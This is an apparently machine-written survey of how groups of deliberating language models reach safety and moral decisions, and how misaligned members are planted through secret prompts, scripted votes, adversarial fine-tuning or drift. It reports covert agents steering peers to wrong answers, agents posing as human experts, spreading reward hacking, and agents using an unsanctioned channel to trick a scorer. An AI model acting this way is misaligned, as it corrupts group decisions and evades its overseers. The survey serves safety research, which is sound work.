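# Collective safety behaviour in groups of deliberating language models with misaligned members

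## How a group of language models deliberates and how a misaligned member is introduced

Companies and researchers now often run language models in groups. Several copies of one model, or several different models, receive the same problem, read one another's answers and make a joint decision, such as whether a patient needs treatment or whether a security alert should go to a human. Researchers who study collective safety behaviour test whether such a group picks the safe option when an unsafe one is available, and whether it still does when some members pursue a different goal from the rest. Developers mostly test their models one at a time, so this research helps show how well those test results apply to models working together.

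A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop and sends messages or takes actions. Each agent has its own standing instructions, called its *system prompt*, which give it a role and goals, and its own record of what has happened so far, called its *context*. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes each agent in a team by its model, its role, its tools, the other agents it can reach and the tasks it starts with. These agents do not share their private reasoning, so they learn from each other only through messages and files in a common folder. A *round* of discussion is one pass in which agents see what others have said and may change their own answer.

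### Where the setting comes from

Debate between AI systems began as a proposal for supervising them. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent wins only if the other loses. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which the paper treats as an empirical question. In a small first experiment, two agents competed to convince an image classifier that saw only six pixels of each picture, and debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

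In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), Du, Li and colleagues had copies of one chatbot debate without a judge, each trying to find the right answer rather than to win. Three agents debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 69.0% for a majority vote without discussion. Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were rather agreeable, and that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

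The two designs have little in common besides the name. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) note in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* that researchers sometimes call the cooperative kind *deliberation*, which is the kind discussed here. In Irving's game, each agent has an opponent with a reason to expose its lies, and the judge is not one of the debaters. In a deliberation, the members judge one another and none is assigned to refute claims, so we need separate evidence to support the hope that truth has the advantage.

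Later work studied safety in cooperative groups. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 consulting and software tasks to single agents and to organisations built from the same model. They report that alignment "does not compose by default", since on average the organisations did better on business goals but worse on ethics, even though none contained a saboteur.

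### One deliberation, step by step

Du and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a problem about the total number of gems in a treasure chest. The chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. Two agents first answer without seeing each other's work. One makes an algebra mistake and answers 225. The other works out that there are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answers 595. Software then copies each agent's solution into the other's context and asks both for an updated response. The first agent now accepts the 140 rubies but miscounts the emeralds and answers 560, while the second stays at 595. After one more exchange both agree on 595, which becomes the group's answer. If a larger group still disagreed, a majority vote would decide the answer.

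The first agent accepted the better argument here, but it did so simply because another agent's worked solution appeared in its context. A persuasive wrong solution would have entered that context the same way.

Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, write the procedure in a general form. Take $N$ agents and a task $x$. Agent $i$ has a system prompt $p_i$ and can see a set of agents $\mathcal{N}_i$, its neighbours. At round $t$ its local context is

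$$h_i^t = \left(x,\; p_i,\; \{m_j^\ell, y_j^\ell : j \in \mathcal{N}_i,\ \ell < t\}\right),$$

that is, the task, its own prompt, and every earlier message $m$ and decision $y$ from its neighbours. From this context the agent produces a new message and a new decision together:

$$(m_i^t, y_i^t) \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid h_i^t).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the language model behind agent $i$, and $\sim$ means that the model samples its output, so the same context can yield different answers on different runs. After $T$ rounds, an *aggregation rule* $\mathcal{A}$ maps the final decisions to one outcome.

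The first answer is private because there are no earlier messages at $t = 0$. A misaligned member is modelled as an ordinary agent that can choose only its own $m$ and $y$ and cannot edit anyone else's prompt or model. Ju and colleagues call it an *insider* when it takes part as a legitimate member while hiding a goal that conflicts with the group's.

### What the experimenter can change

The experimenter chooses almost every term in those formulas. The prompts $p_i$ may be identical or assign different roles, and the models $\pi_i$ may be copies of one model or a mixture. Wynn and colleagues built ten three-agent groups from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. On a common-sense test, all ten groups scored lower after discussion than they did by simply voting on their first answers.

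An agent's neighbour set determines which other agents' responses it sees. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared three arrangements of five Qwen2.5-7B agents on grade-school mathematics. After two rounds, accuracy was 88.7% when every agent saw every other, 90.3% when each saw only some, and 73.0% when a central agent collected the responses and wrote the update. A vote with no discussion reached 94.0%. The agents in this study speak simultaneously, each responding to the previous round. In a sequential discussion, later speakers also see what earlier ones have said in the same round. An agent's position can also affect the final decision. In the framework that *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes, the first agent's solution becomes the outcome if voting does not produce a decision in time.

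Agents may exchange votes alone or votes with arguments, and the experimenter can remove the arguments to measure their effect. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tested seven rules for combining the agents' answers into a group decision. In four of them, agents vote by choosing one answer, ranking the answers, approving as many as they like, or dividing 25 points among them. The other three are consensus rules, which require agreement from more than half of the agents, more than 66%, or all of them. Voting did better on reasoning tasks and consensus did better on knowledge tasks. Approval voting failed to produce a decision in 59% of cases because the agents often approved every answer. In other systems, a judge makes the decision, or one member reads the others' opinions and decides alone.

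Researchers still disagree about whether discussion adds anything to a vote. Choi and colleagues argue that on average it does not. They model an agent's belief as a tally of support for each answer. An agent with four units for the right answer and one for the wrong one answers correctly 80% of the time. In each round it adds the answers it sees to its tally. If all five members, itself included, hold the same belief, it sees on average four right answers and one wrong one, so its tally becomes eight to two and its chance of being right is still 80%. That chance can rise or fall in a single run, but its expected value stays the same, which makes it a martingale.

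According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), that result requires a symmetry condition, that an agent's belief equals the average of its neighbours' beliefs, and a rival theory gives conditions under which debate beats the initial vote. Experimental results are also mixed. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports little gain over voting for Qwen2.5-3B but a persistent gain for Qwen3-4B. The effect probably depends on whether the model can tell a good argument from a bad one, an ability that a misaligned member would also test.

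### Four ways to make a member misaligned

The easiest way to introduce a misaligned member is to give a model secret instructions. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, covertly told some of five peers to pick a wrong answer and build a plausible case for it. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, changed one player's objective but not its role in Werewolf, a party game in which players hide their roles. The player's private reasoning shifted consistently, but its public messages showed little trace of the change. In a deployment, such instructions could come from an operator with a private interest or an attacker who has slipped them into an agent's context. The method's weakness is that it relies on the model to play the part well. When Yang, Ding and colleagues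 (2026), in *Among Us*, added a member with a malicious prompt to a debating group, accuracy on graph problems fell from 57.8% to 46.0%, yet the score on one instruction-following test rose from 43.8% to 61.4%.

A fixed script removes that uncertainty, because the experimenter knows exactly how much misaligned behaviour enters the group. Drawing on research on committed minorities, Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, add *committed agents* to a population of security monitors. The committed agents always vote to dismiss the alert, whatever the others say. They represent agents that keep following an injected goal, rely on poisoned tools or data, or run in a compromised deployment. But a scripted agent never adapts its case to its listeners, so it is a poor test of what a clever adversary could do.

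Training a model to be misaligned brings it closer to a clever adversary. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on wrong and unsafe outputs, and in another variant rewarded a model for responses that a normal reward system would penalise. They also tried adding a "malicious" direction to the model's internal activity while it runs, a method halfway between prompting and training. The obvious real-world counterpart is a tampered model that an organisation obtains from someone else. Ju and colleagues went further and trained their misaligned member against a simulation of the other members, which corresponds to an attacker who has transcripts of the group and time to practise.

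The remaining route is drift, in which nobody instructs the member to misbehave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), the researchers planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents and found that some other agents cheated before any of their neighbours had. They then tested whether large teams or failing teammates could explain this. Drift also happens outside planned experiments. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned channel in July 2026, during an incident in which agents spent days trying to trick a scoring system. Drift may be the most realistic case, and it is the hardest to study because the experimenter does not choose which members drift or when.

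In distributed computing, the worst kind of faulty member, one that may behave arbitrarily, is called *Byzantine*, and a classical result bounds how many such members a group can tolerate. This theory applies only loosely to language models. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard theory assumes a fixed and known number of bad members, whereas in a deployed system the number can grow as an infection spreads or a supply-chain compromise takes effect.

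### Three measurements

To measure a misaligned member's effect, researchers need the *isolated judgement* (what an agent decides with no information about peers), the *benign baseline* (what a group of only aligned agents decides) and the result for the *attacked group*. Magistrali and Shani collect all three by asking a lone agent about an alert, letting 12 honest agents interact for 15 rounds, and then replacing some of them with committed agents.

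Skipping the middle measurement, of a group with no adversary, can badly mislead. Two of their alerts differed only in whether one minor record was missing. Agents working alone dismissed the two at rates 0.043 apart, but in the honest population, when agents could not see one another's reasons, the gap was 0.28. Srinivasan and colleagues found a larger effect in teams that built software to detect sepsis. With the model Mythos Preview, the team's software caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's software did. With Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. If someone had placed an insider in the Mythos team and compared the result only with a single agent, they would have attributed to the insider a drop in performance that occurs without one.

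Designs also differ in ways that affect the comparison. Yang and colleagues add a malicious model to five benign ones, so the attacked group is larger than the baseline group, while Magistrali and Shani replace members and keep the size fixed. Ju and colleagues count only the benign agents' votes in their debate experiment, and in Ko's design a single benign agent decides after reading what its peers wrote, so in both a misaligned member can do harm only by influencing a benign agent's vote or decision.

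### The weight of a vote and the influence of a voter

Why that matters is easiest to see with five voters and a question that has one safe and one unsafe answer. Suppose each voter independently errs with probability $q$. The majority is wrong when at least three err:

$$P = \sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k} q^k (1-q)^{5-k}.$$

For $q = 0.2$ the terms are 0.0512, 0.0064 and 0.0003, which add up to 5.8%. If two of the five always vote wrongly, the group fails when any of the other three errs, so the probability of failure rises to $1 - 0.8^3$, or 48.8%. The three aligned voters are as reliable as before, so none of this increase comes from persuasion.

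| Group | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|
| Five aligned voters, each errs 20% of the time | 5.8% |
| Two of the five always vote wrongly, no influence | 48.8% |
| Two wrong voters join the original five, no influence | 26.3% |
| Five voters, pressure raises each one's error to 70% | 83.7% |
| Two always vote wrongly, pressure raises the other three to 70% | 97.3% |

The fourth row shows only influence. Every vote still counts equally and no voter has a fixed position, but something has changed the voters' minds. It is impossible to distinguish the second row from a milder version of the fourth by the group's failure rate alone, because five voters who each err about 49% of the time also produce a wrong majority 48.8% of the time. Excluding the two bad votes in the second row leaves three voters who each err 20% of the time and cuts the chance of a wrong majority from 48.8% to 10.4%,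 but the fourth row has no fixed bad votes to exclude. *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (2026) handles influence and bad votes separately, correcting messages during the discussion and then removing suspected agents from the final count in case their votes skew the result even though their arguments could not.

A stricter voting rule also changes how often an unsafe action passes. If the action needs all five votes and two corrupt members approve it, it passes only when all three aligned members err, which happens 0.8% of the time. But requiring unanimity lets any one member block a good proposal.

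In a real deliberation the two effects occur together, because a vote that others can see is also evidence to them. In the tally model of Choi and colleagues, for example, the agent with four units for the right answer and one for the wrong one has an 80% chance of being right. If two of the five members always answer wrongly, the agent sees on average 2.4 right answers and 2.6 wrong ones. After one round its tally becomes 6.4 to 3.6, and its chance of being right falls to 64%. The model ignores the content of arguments, so the figure is only an illustration, but members who always answer wrongly remove the symmetry that kept the average steady.

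The table also assumes that voters err independently, and this is its weakest point. The assumption comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, the classical result that large majorities of better-than-chance voters are nearly always right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's conditions: equal competence, better-than-chance reliability, independence, and exactly one choice from two options. Language models violate independence heavily. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label sentence pairs and measured an average correlation of $\bar\phi = 0.391$ between their errors. The effective number of independent votes is then

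$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The panel was right 72.0% of the time, where independent voters with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%.

Voting helps even less when the voters are copies of one model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as fact-checking and code review. Repeated samples from the same model had a median latent error correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three such samples was barely better than one. If five aligned voters are perfect copies that err together 20% of the time, the group fails 20% of the time, compared with 5.8% if their errors were independent. Replacing two of the copies with members that always vote wrong leaves the failure rate at 20%, because the other three are either all right,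 and win three to two, or all wrong already. In a group of near-identical copies, a misaligned minority can therefore change the decision mainly by influencing how the other members vote.

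## How groups with shared or mixed prompts settle moral and safety questions when no member is misaligned

Aligned agents often change their answers to moral questions after discussing them. Most of the evidence comes from moral dilemmas rather than operational safety decisions, because psychologists have standard sets of dilemmas and, for some of them, millions of human answers. Groups usually end up more united than their members were at the start, and often more extreme. On dilemmas about hurting one person to help several, groups of identical models also become more willing to accept the harm.

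### Which way discussion moves a group

The clearest shift in a single direction comes from copies of one model sharing one prompt. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, gave six models classic dilemmas, such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. Each model first rated alone, from 1 to 7, how acceptable the harmful act was. Then two or three copies discussed the same dilemma for six rounds, with instructions to work toward a shared judgement, and each copy gave a final rating in private. The analysis used the model

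$$\text{logit}\,\Pr(Y \le k) = \kappa_k - \beta\,\text{Group} + \text{dilemma effects},$$

where $Y$ is the rating, $k$ is any point on the scale, $\kappa_k$ is that point's threshold and Group is 1 after a discussion and 0 for a lone agent. A positive $\beta$ means that groups give higher ratings.

Discussion raised ratings over all dilemmas taken together ($\beta = 0.31$). For personal dilemmas, where the agent must do the harm directly, $\beta$ was 0.594, which multiplies the odds of a rating above any given point by about 1.8. An act that lone agents rate above the midpoint half the time would therefore get such a rating about 64% of the time after discussion. Ratings for impersonal dilemmas, such as flipping a switch that diverts a trolley, did not change significantly. Triads ($\beta = 0.572$) and pairs ($\beta = 0.712$) did not differ reliably. All six models shifted, but GPT-4.1 did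 so reliably only in triads.

Philosophers call a judgement *utilitarian* when it depends on the total welfare of everyone affected. Human groups also become more utilitarian, and one recent study traced this to greater attention to consequences. The models seem to differ, and the better-supported explanation for their shift is greater tolerance of harm. On a separate questionnaire, five of the six models became more willing to accept harm as a means to a good end. Keshmirian and colleagues also report a pooled rise in impartiality, meaning equal concern for strangers and friends, but their individual estimates are negative for five of the six models.

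*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) found much less of a common direction. It used the Greatest Good Benchmark, 90 statements about impartiality and harm that an agent rates from 1 to 7. Six models rated every statement 12 times alone. Groups of six agents, either copies of one model or one agent from each model, then discussed the statements for four rounds, speaking in turn. Lone agents received the same prompt as group members, including the line saying they belonged to a group. The first speaker in each group answered much as a lone agent did, so any later difference must have arisen during the discussion.

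Most differences between lone agents and groups of copies were tiny. The effect size $r$, which is 0 when two sets of answers do not differ, was below 0.1 in ten of the twelve comparisons. In the other two, it was 0.12 for Gemini and 0.32 for Llama on reworded statements. About half the differences were statistically significant, but the test overstates the certainty because it treated the answers of a group's six members as independent, even though most groups had converged. Answers that did move tended to shift toward the ends of the scale.

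Rewording the statements seems to have changed the ratings more than discussing them did. One statement holds that causing extreme pain in an experiment is right if it guarantees a painkiller for millions, and its reversed version holds that it is right to let the millions suffer instead. The researchers also reversed the rating scale, so a consistent agent should give the same number both times. For most models answering alone, scores on harm statements moved substantially, in some cases across the neutral point. The largest group effect in the study, $r = 0.42$ for mixed groups on harm statements, disappeared when the statements were reversed. An apparent change in a group's values may therefore be a change in how it handles one phrasing. The test is imperfect, since an agent could consistently think both options wrong.

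A third experiment compared groups' choices with human opinion. In *The Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Todorov, Müller and colleagues gave five different models a shared prompt and 1,000 dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The models voted privately and, if they disagreed, debated for up to five rounds. They were unanimous in 364 cases before debate and in 947 by the end.

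To compare the groups' choices with people's, the researchers estimated how much each of nine attributes, such as being human rather than an animal, raises a party's chance of survival. The average distance from the human figures was 0.209 for the pooled first votes and 0.315 for the final decisions. For humans versus animals, the distance rose from 0.030 to 0.368 because, after deliberating, the groups almost always saved the humans, while people did so less consistently. The groups moved closer to people on age and gender.

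Part of that increase comes from how votes are counted rather than from debate. Suppose four models always save the human and the fifth always saves the animal. Their pooled votes favour the human 80% of the time, but a majority vote favours the human every time, even without discussion. Comparing each model's own votes before and after debate avoids this problem and shows a smaller change. The average distance from human preferences rose from 0.277 to 0.313, and one model, Qwen, accounts for all of the rise. Qwen began closest to human preferences, at 0.111, and ended at 0.320. The other four moved slightly closer on average. The firmest result is that the models became alike, with distances ranging from 0.111 to 0.373 before debate and from 0.305 to 0.320 after it.

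Discussion does not always make groups more extreme. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), groups without special instructions moved by only −0.09 scale points on average across 24 configurations, though individual configurations moved further up or down (standard deviation 0.56).

### Convergence on a shared position

Groups converge largely because members in the minority give way to the majority, which strengthens the group's initial lean. In the Moral Machine debates, the odds of changing its vote were about 27 times as high for an agent that started in the minority as for one that started in the majority, after adjusting for the model, the type of dilemma and the length of the arguments.

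It is harder to tell whether agents in the minority changed their answers because they were outnumbered or because they were persuaded. Erisken and colleagues had a language model label the reasons agents gave for their answers, and it attributed 62.8% of Claude's relevant responses to peer pressure, 42.7% of Llama's and 0.2% of Gemini's. But the peer pressure label covered phrases such as "others make a good point", which could equally describe honest persuasion. The researchers had also chosen a prompt that made most groups converge within four rounds. Laboratory conformity tests are better at separating pressure from persuasion because they control the peers' answers.

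Some convergence would happen without any peers. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) paired every group run with a run in which the same agents worked alone. The variance in the lone agents' positions fell by 44% on average. Groups still ended less diverse than their solo counterparts in 98 of 108 comparisons, and they ended more extreme rather than at a compromise. In 53 runs, every agent that held a position ended on the same side. An experiment that compares a group's last round with its first, without a solo run, will overstate the effect of discussion.

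A group does not always settle on the option its members initially prefer. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated populations of agents that all ran the same language model and played a coordination game. Random pairs of agents each choose one of two words and score points if they match, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. Populations sometimes amplified the model's initial preference, sometimes developed a preference where single agents had none, and sometimes settled on the word that single agents disfavoured. With the pair *straight* and *gay*, single Llama agents preferred *straight*, but populations of six or more tended to settle on *gay*. A standard model of the game, in which each agent has a fixed preference, produces only amplification. The other two outcomes seem to depend on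 how the language model responds to its recent history, which cannot be observed by asking it one question with an empty memory. The game has no moral content, and the researchers use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual and group preferences, rather than a conflict with human values.

### Facts that drop out of the discussion

A group can also change its mind because it stops mentioning the facts that supported its earlier view. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, broke 710 ethical disputes and 1,044 news issues into short factual statements and marked as critical those whose omission could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position, yes or no. After each round, the researchers checked which facts still appeared in any agent's message, using the score

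$$f^{(j)} = \frac{|\mathcal{B} \cap \hat{\mathcal{B}}^{(j)}|}{|\mathcal{B} \cup \hat{\mathcal{B}}^{(j)}|},$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the set of facts handed out and $\hat{\mathcal{B}}^{(j)}$ the set found after round $j$. A score of 1 means that every fact survived.

After three rounds, groups had lost between about a fifth and nearly three quarters of the critical facts, depending on the model and the kind of issue. Discussion made the loss worse. On news issues, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19.2% of critical facts over three rounds without interaction and 67.8% when every agent read what all the others wrote. The remaining facts were more abstract than the lost ones. In a discussion of universal basic income, for example, agents began with specific evidence and conditions and ended with general claims.

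Agents may still have a fact in their context when their last messages omit it, so the score measures what they repeat rather than what they can still use. The loss matters most when later readers see only the last messages. GPT-5 judged that the facts surviving in the third round gave a misleading picture of the original issue in 64.5% of ethical cases and 58.4% of news cases, even when it could use every fact that any agent had kept.

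As facts disappeared, the groups tended to settle on the answer that the same model gave when asked directly. The final majority matched that answer in 59% to 76% of cases, even though the researchers had assigned the agents different starting positions.

### Who speaks first

The order of speaking can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide who was at fault in 1,000 disputed posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Two models either answered simultaneously, with up to four rounds to revise, or spoke in turn (round-robin).

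When the models answered simultaneously, GPT hardly ever changed its verdict. Against Gemini, it did so in 6 of 1,000 dilemmas, while Gemini changed its verdict in 412, almost nine out of ten of the 464 on which they first disagreed. In the round-robin format, GPT often went along with the model that spoke before it. Nearly 90% of its discussions with Claude ended in one round when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% did when GPT spoke first, fewer than the 66% in which the two agreed independently.

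To separate these effects, the researchers fitted a model in which the score of verdict $v$ for model $m$ in round $r$ is

$$\theta_{mv} + \phi_{dv} + \alpha_m \mathbf{1}[v = v_{m,r-1}] + \gamma_m^{\text{prev}} n_v^{\text{prev}} + \gamma_m^{\text{within}} n_v^{\text{within}}.$$

The first term captures the model's general preference for the verdict, and the second captures the facts of dilemma $d$. The third measures how strongly the model repeats its own last verdict. The last two measure how much each matching verdict influences the model, first for verdicts from earlier rounds and then for those from earlier speakers in the same round.

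| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas in which it revised its first verdict, simultaneous format | 0.6–3.1% | 28.2–34.1% | 33.3–41.2% |
| Odds multiplier for its own last verdict | 8.27 | 4.49 | 2.83 |
| Odds multiplier per matching verdict from earlier rounds | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.01 |
| Odds multiplier per matching verdict earlier in the same round | 8.68 | 1.05 | 5.21 |

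GPT therefore appears to be the hardest of the three models to influence in the simultaneous format and the easiest in the other, plausibly because in the simultaneous format it gives its own answer before it sees another opinion. Testing only one format would give a developer a poor idea of how easily other models could influence it. Each experiment ran once and the models are now old, so the individual numbers may not apply to current models.

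First speakers also had an outsize effect on group decisions in *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation* (Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney, 2024), in which groups of five GPT-3.5 agents, each prompted with a nationality, discussed international politics. Yet first speakers with minority opinions often stated a different opinion before anyone else had spoken, apparently because they inferred the group's likely view from the other agents' nationalities alone.

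### Personas that do not hold

The same experiment shows why assigning different roles may fail to keep agents' opinions different. Baltaji and colleagues asked each agent privately for its opinion before and after the discussion. In 3.12% of debate messages, an agent spoke as a different nationality. After the debates, 15.59% of private opinions matched neither the agent's original opinion nor anything anyone had said. Telling the agents to defend their opinions made both problems worse, as the rates in friendlier collaborations were 0.26% and 8.85%. Even in groups of five agents who all started with the same opinion, 29% of agents gave a different one afterwards. Some of this is probably randomness in a weak model's output.

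In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), groups whose personas had different areas of expertise started with more varied ideas than uniform groups but lost variety at a similar rate each round.

### One model or several, one prompt or many

Giving agents different prompts widens the initial range of opinions, and that range can affect the result. In the nationality experiment, the initial spread of opinions influenced the group's decision more than the instruction to debate or collaborate did. A prompt can also preserve disagreement. When Wan and colleagues told agents to be stubborn, the agents' positions stayed much more varied than with the default prompt.

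But the stubborn groups lost facts almost as fast as the others. Giving agents different personas adds no knowledge if they all run on the same model, and it does not guarantee better judgement. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models and found that teams with the most dissimilar personas were less accurate than teams of the same size and budget debating without personas. The loss seems to come from using personas at all rather than from their variety. The survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reports that most debates use a single base model and that few studies test the effect of persona diversity separately.

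An instruction about how to treat agreement may change models' behaviour more than a persona does. Sachdeva and van Nuenen first told their models to prioritise the correct verdict and not to change it merely to agree. When they gave all members a revised prompt that put more weight on consensus, GPT's revision rate rose fivefold against Claude and eighteenfold against Gemini. Agreement rose much less, by three to ten percentage points for GPT's two pairings, partly because models answering simultaneously sometimes swapped positions.

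Wan and colleagues found that a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of critical facts on news issues, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT versions. Most of this gain probably comes from including models that repeat more facts, so it is limited evidence that combining models with different training and habits helps. When every agent saw every other, groups of copies kept 32.2% with GPT-4.1, 64.8% with Gemini and 71.5% with Qwen. These average 56.2%, close to the mixed group's score, and the Qwen group did better than the mixed group.

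Mixed groups also converge. The Moral Machine groups contained models from five developers and still reached unanimity in almost 95% of cases. Their pooled first votes were closer to human preferences than those of four of the five models alone, because the models' errors partly cancelled out. A designer who wants this benefit of mixing models would need to record the votes before the agents begin to talk.

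### When a change of judgement is a failure

Most of these studies cannot show whether a change after discussion is an improvement. Keshmirian and colleagues and Erisken and colleagues each compare groups with the same models answering alone, which shows that answers change but gives no reason to prefer the earlier ones. Someone who thinks it right to sacrifice one person to save five will consider the utilitarian shift progress, while a hospital bound by a duty to do no harm will consider it dangerous. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts on which human commenters disagreed, so their revision rates do not measure accuracy.

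Todorov and colleagues have an outside standard, the average choices of people in the Moral Machine, but they decline to say that the groups became morally worse. Those people answered alone, and they too might have become more extreme if they had debated in groups of five. Nobody has the data to check. The average also includes careless and prejudiced choices, so moving away from it does not always make a group's choices morally worse.

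Wan and colleagues come closest to showing that discussion does harm. They selected ethical cases on which human judges largely agreed and a single model had already given the right answer. After discussion, the group was wrong in 19.2% of them. Because the selection left out every case that the single model got wrong, discussion could only lower the score. If a model alone is right in 80 cases out of 100, the group would get about 15 of those wrong and would have to correct about 15 of the other 20 to break even. That is a high proportion, but the experiment did not measure how many wrong answers the group would correct.

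Consistency is a more useful test for safety because it doesn't require agreement on which moral theory is right. If a group blames a different person depending on which agent spoke first, or endorses an act but rejects it when the question is reworded with the same meaning, at least one of its answers is unjustified. The honest security monitors that Magistrali and Shani studied fail this kind of test because, as a group, they treated two nearly identical alerts very differently.

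## How an agent's safety judgement changes when its peers disagree

An agent may call an item safe when it works alone and unsafe after reading what other agents said about it. This change is *conformity* if the peers' answers caused it without giving the agent a better reason for it. A misaligned participant usually has only one vote, so the harm it can do depends largely on how readily the others give up a correct judgement.

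### The Asch experiment with a model as the subject

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked each subject which of three lines matched a standard line. The other participants worked for Asch, and on most trials they all gave the same wrong answer before the subject spoke. The task was easy, yet subjects went along with the group on about 32% of those trials.

Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, gave twelve open models a version of this test. The model sees an image with a reference line, colour or box of dots and must say which of two options, A or B, matches it. The prompt also lists answers from $N$ invented participants, usually all wrong. Conformity is the probability $p_{\text{wrong}}(N)$ that the model then gives the wrong letter. They kept only images that the model always got right alone, so its errors must come from the added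 text. Some models went from perfect accuracy to almost always repeating the group's mistake.

Current models also conform, but mainly towards answers they could have given themselves. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, to fill a blank in a sentence 100 times. They then asked each model to choose between its most common answer and another word, first alone and then after up to ten invented participants had all chosen the other word. When the model had sometimes used the other word itself, ten peers made it choose that word 49 percentage points more often on average. When it had never used the word, the shift was 30 points if the word was close in meaning and zero if it was far. Much of this shift is harmless, since neither of two near-synonyms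 is wrong. But the researchers suggest that someone could lead a model a long way through small, plausible steps, though they did not test this.

### What makes the pressure stronger

Human conformity levels off after three or four confederates. Most of the models Bellina tested conformed more and more as the group grew to ten, while the shift in the six frontier models grew little beyond five peers.

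Agreement among the peers matters as much as their number. Bellina's main test model conformed far less when a fifth of the listed answers were correct, and hardly at all when half were. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) reports the same pattern in 23 open models. A unanimous group of four wrong peers overturned 22.8% of correct answers on the general-knowledge test MMLU, and one correct dissenter reduced this to 15.3%. An aligned member that states the safe answer may therefore keep others from giving way. But in one experiment in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025), a lone dissenter made the model Qwen2-72B more likely to follow a wrong majority.

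Models also conform more on harder questions. In Bellina's colour task, the rank correlation between difficulty and conformity was 0.97. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that models which reliably solve a task conform in 10.4% of cases, much less often than Asch's human subjects did. It also reports that each model conforms most on the tasks it finds hardest.

It is less clear whether better models conform less in general. Hussain and Nielbo found that more accurate models did ($r = -0.64$ on MMLU), while the number of parameters made no difference. *LLMs Trust Their Own* found no significant relationship across twelve models. Bellina's tests found none between confidence and conformity either, but they used only images that the models had already got right, which left little room for one to appear. Conformity probably depends on whether the model can check the particular answer. In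 Hussain and Nielbo's study, wrong peers overturned 71.0% of the models' correct answers on SimpleQA, a test of isolated facts such as dates.

How much a model conforms depends on how its peers are described, even when their answers stay the same. Bellina's models conformed about 15% more when the prompt called the participants scientists, judges or police officers, and less when it called them children or chatbots. Telling a model that it and its peers belonged to the same arbitrary group, such as "Group X", also raised conformity. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) finds that the claimed source of a belief can influence a model more than the belief's content, including on moral questions, and that human experts have more influence than other language models. A misaligned agent that passes for a human expert may therefore do more damage than one known to be a model.

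Researchers disagree about where this deference comes from. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* suggests that models learn it when developers train them to follow instructions and cooperate. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points to tests in which such training reduced conformity, sharply in Gemma-2 and Llama-3, and infers that models acquire the tendency from their earlier training on text. Both could be right if instruction training makes a model less likely to conform to anonymous peers but more likely to defer to peers with credentials.

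### Peers that give reasons

In most Asch-type tests, the peers only state an answer, but members of a deliberating group also argue for theirs. In the experiments by Ko and colleagues, the covert adversaries among the five peers all argued for the same wrong option, and the representative, the agent that alone made the decision, read their reasons.

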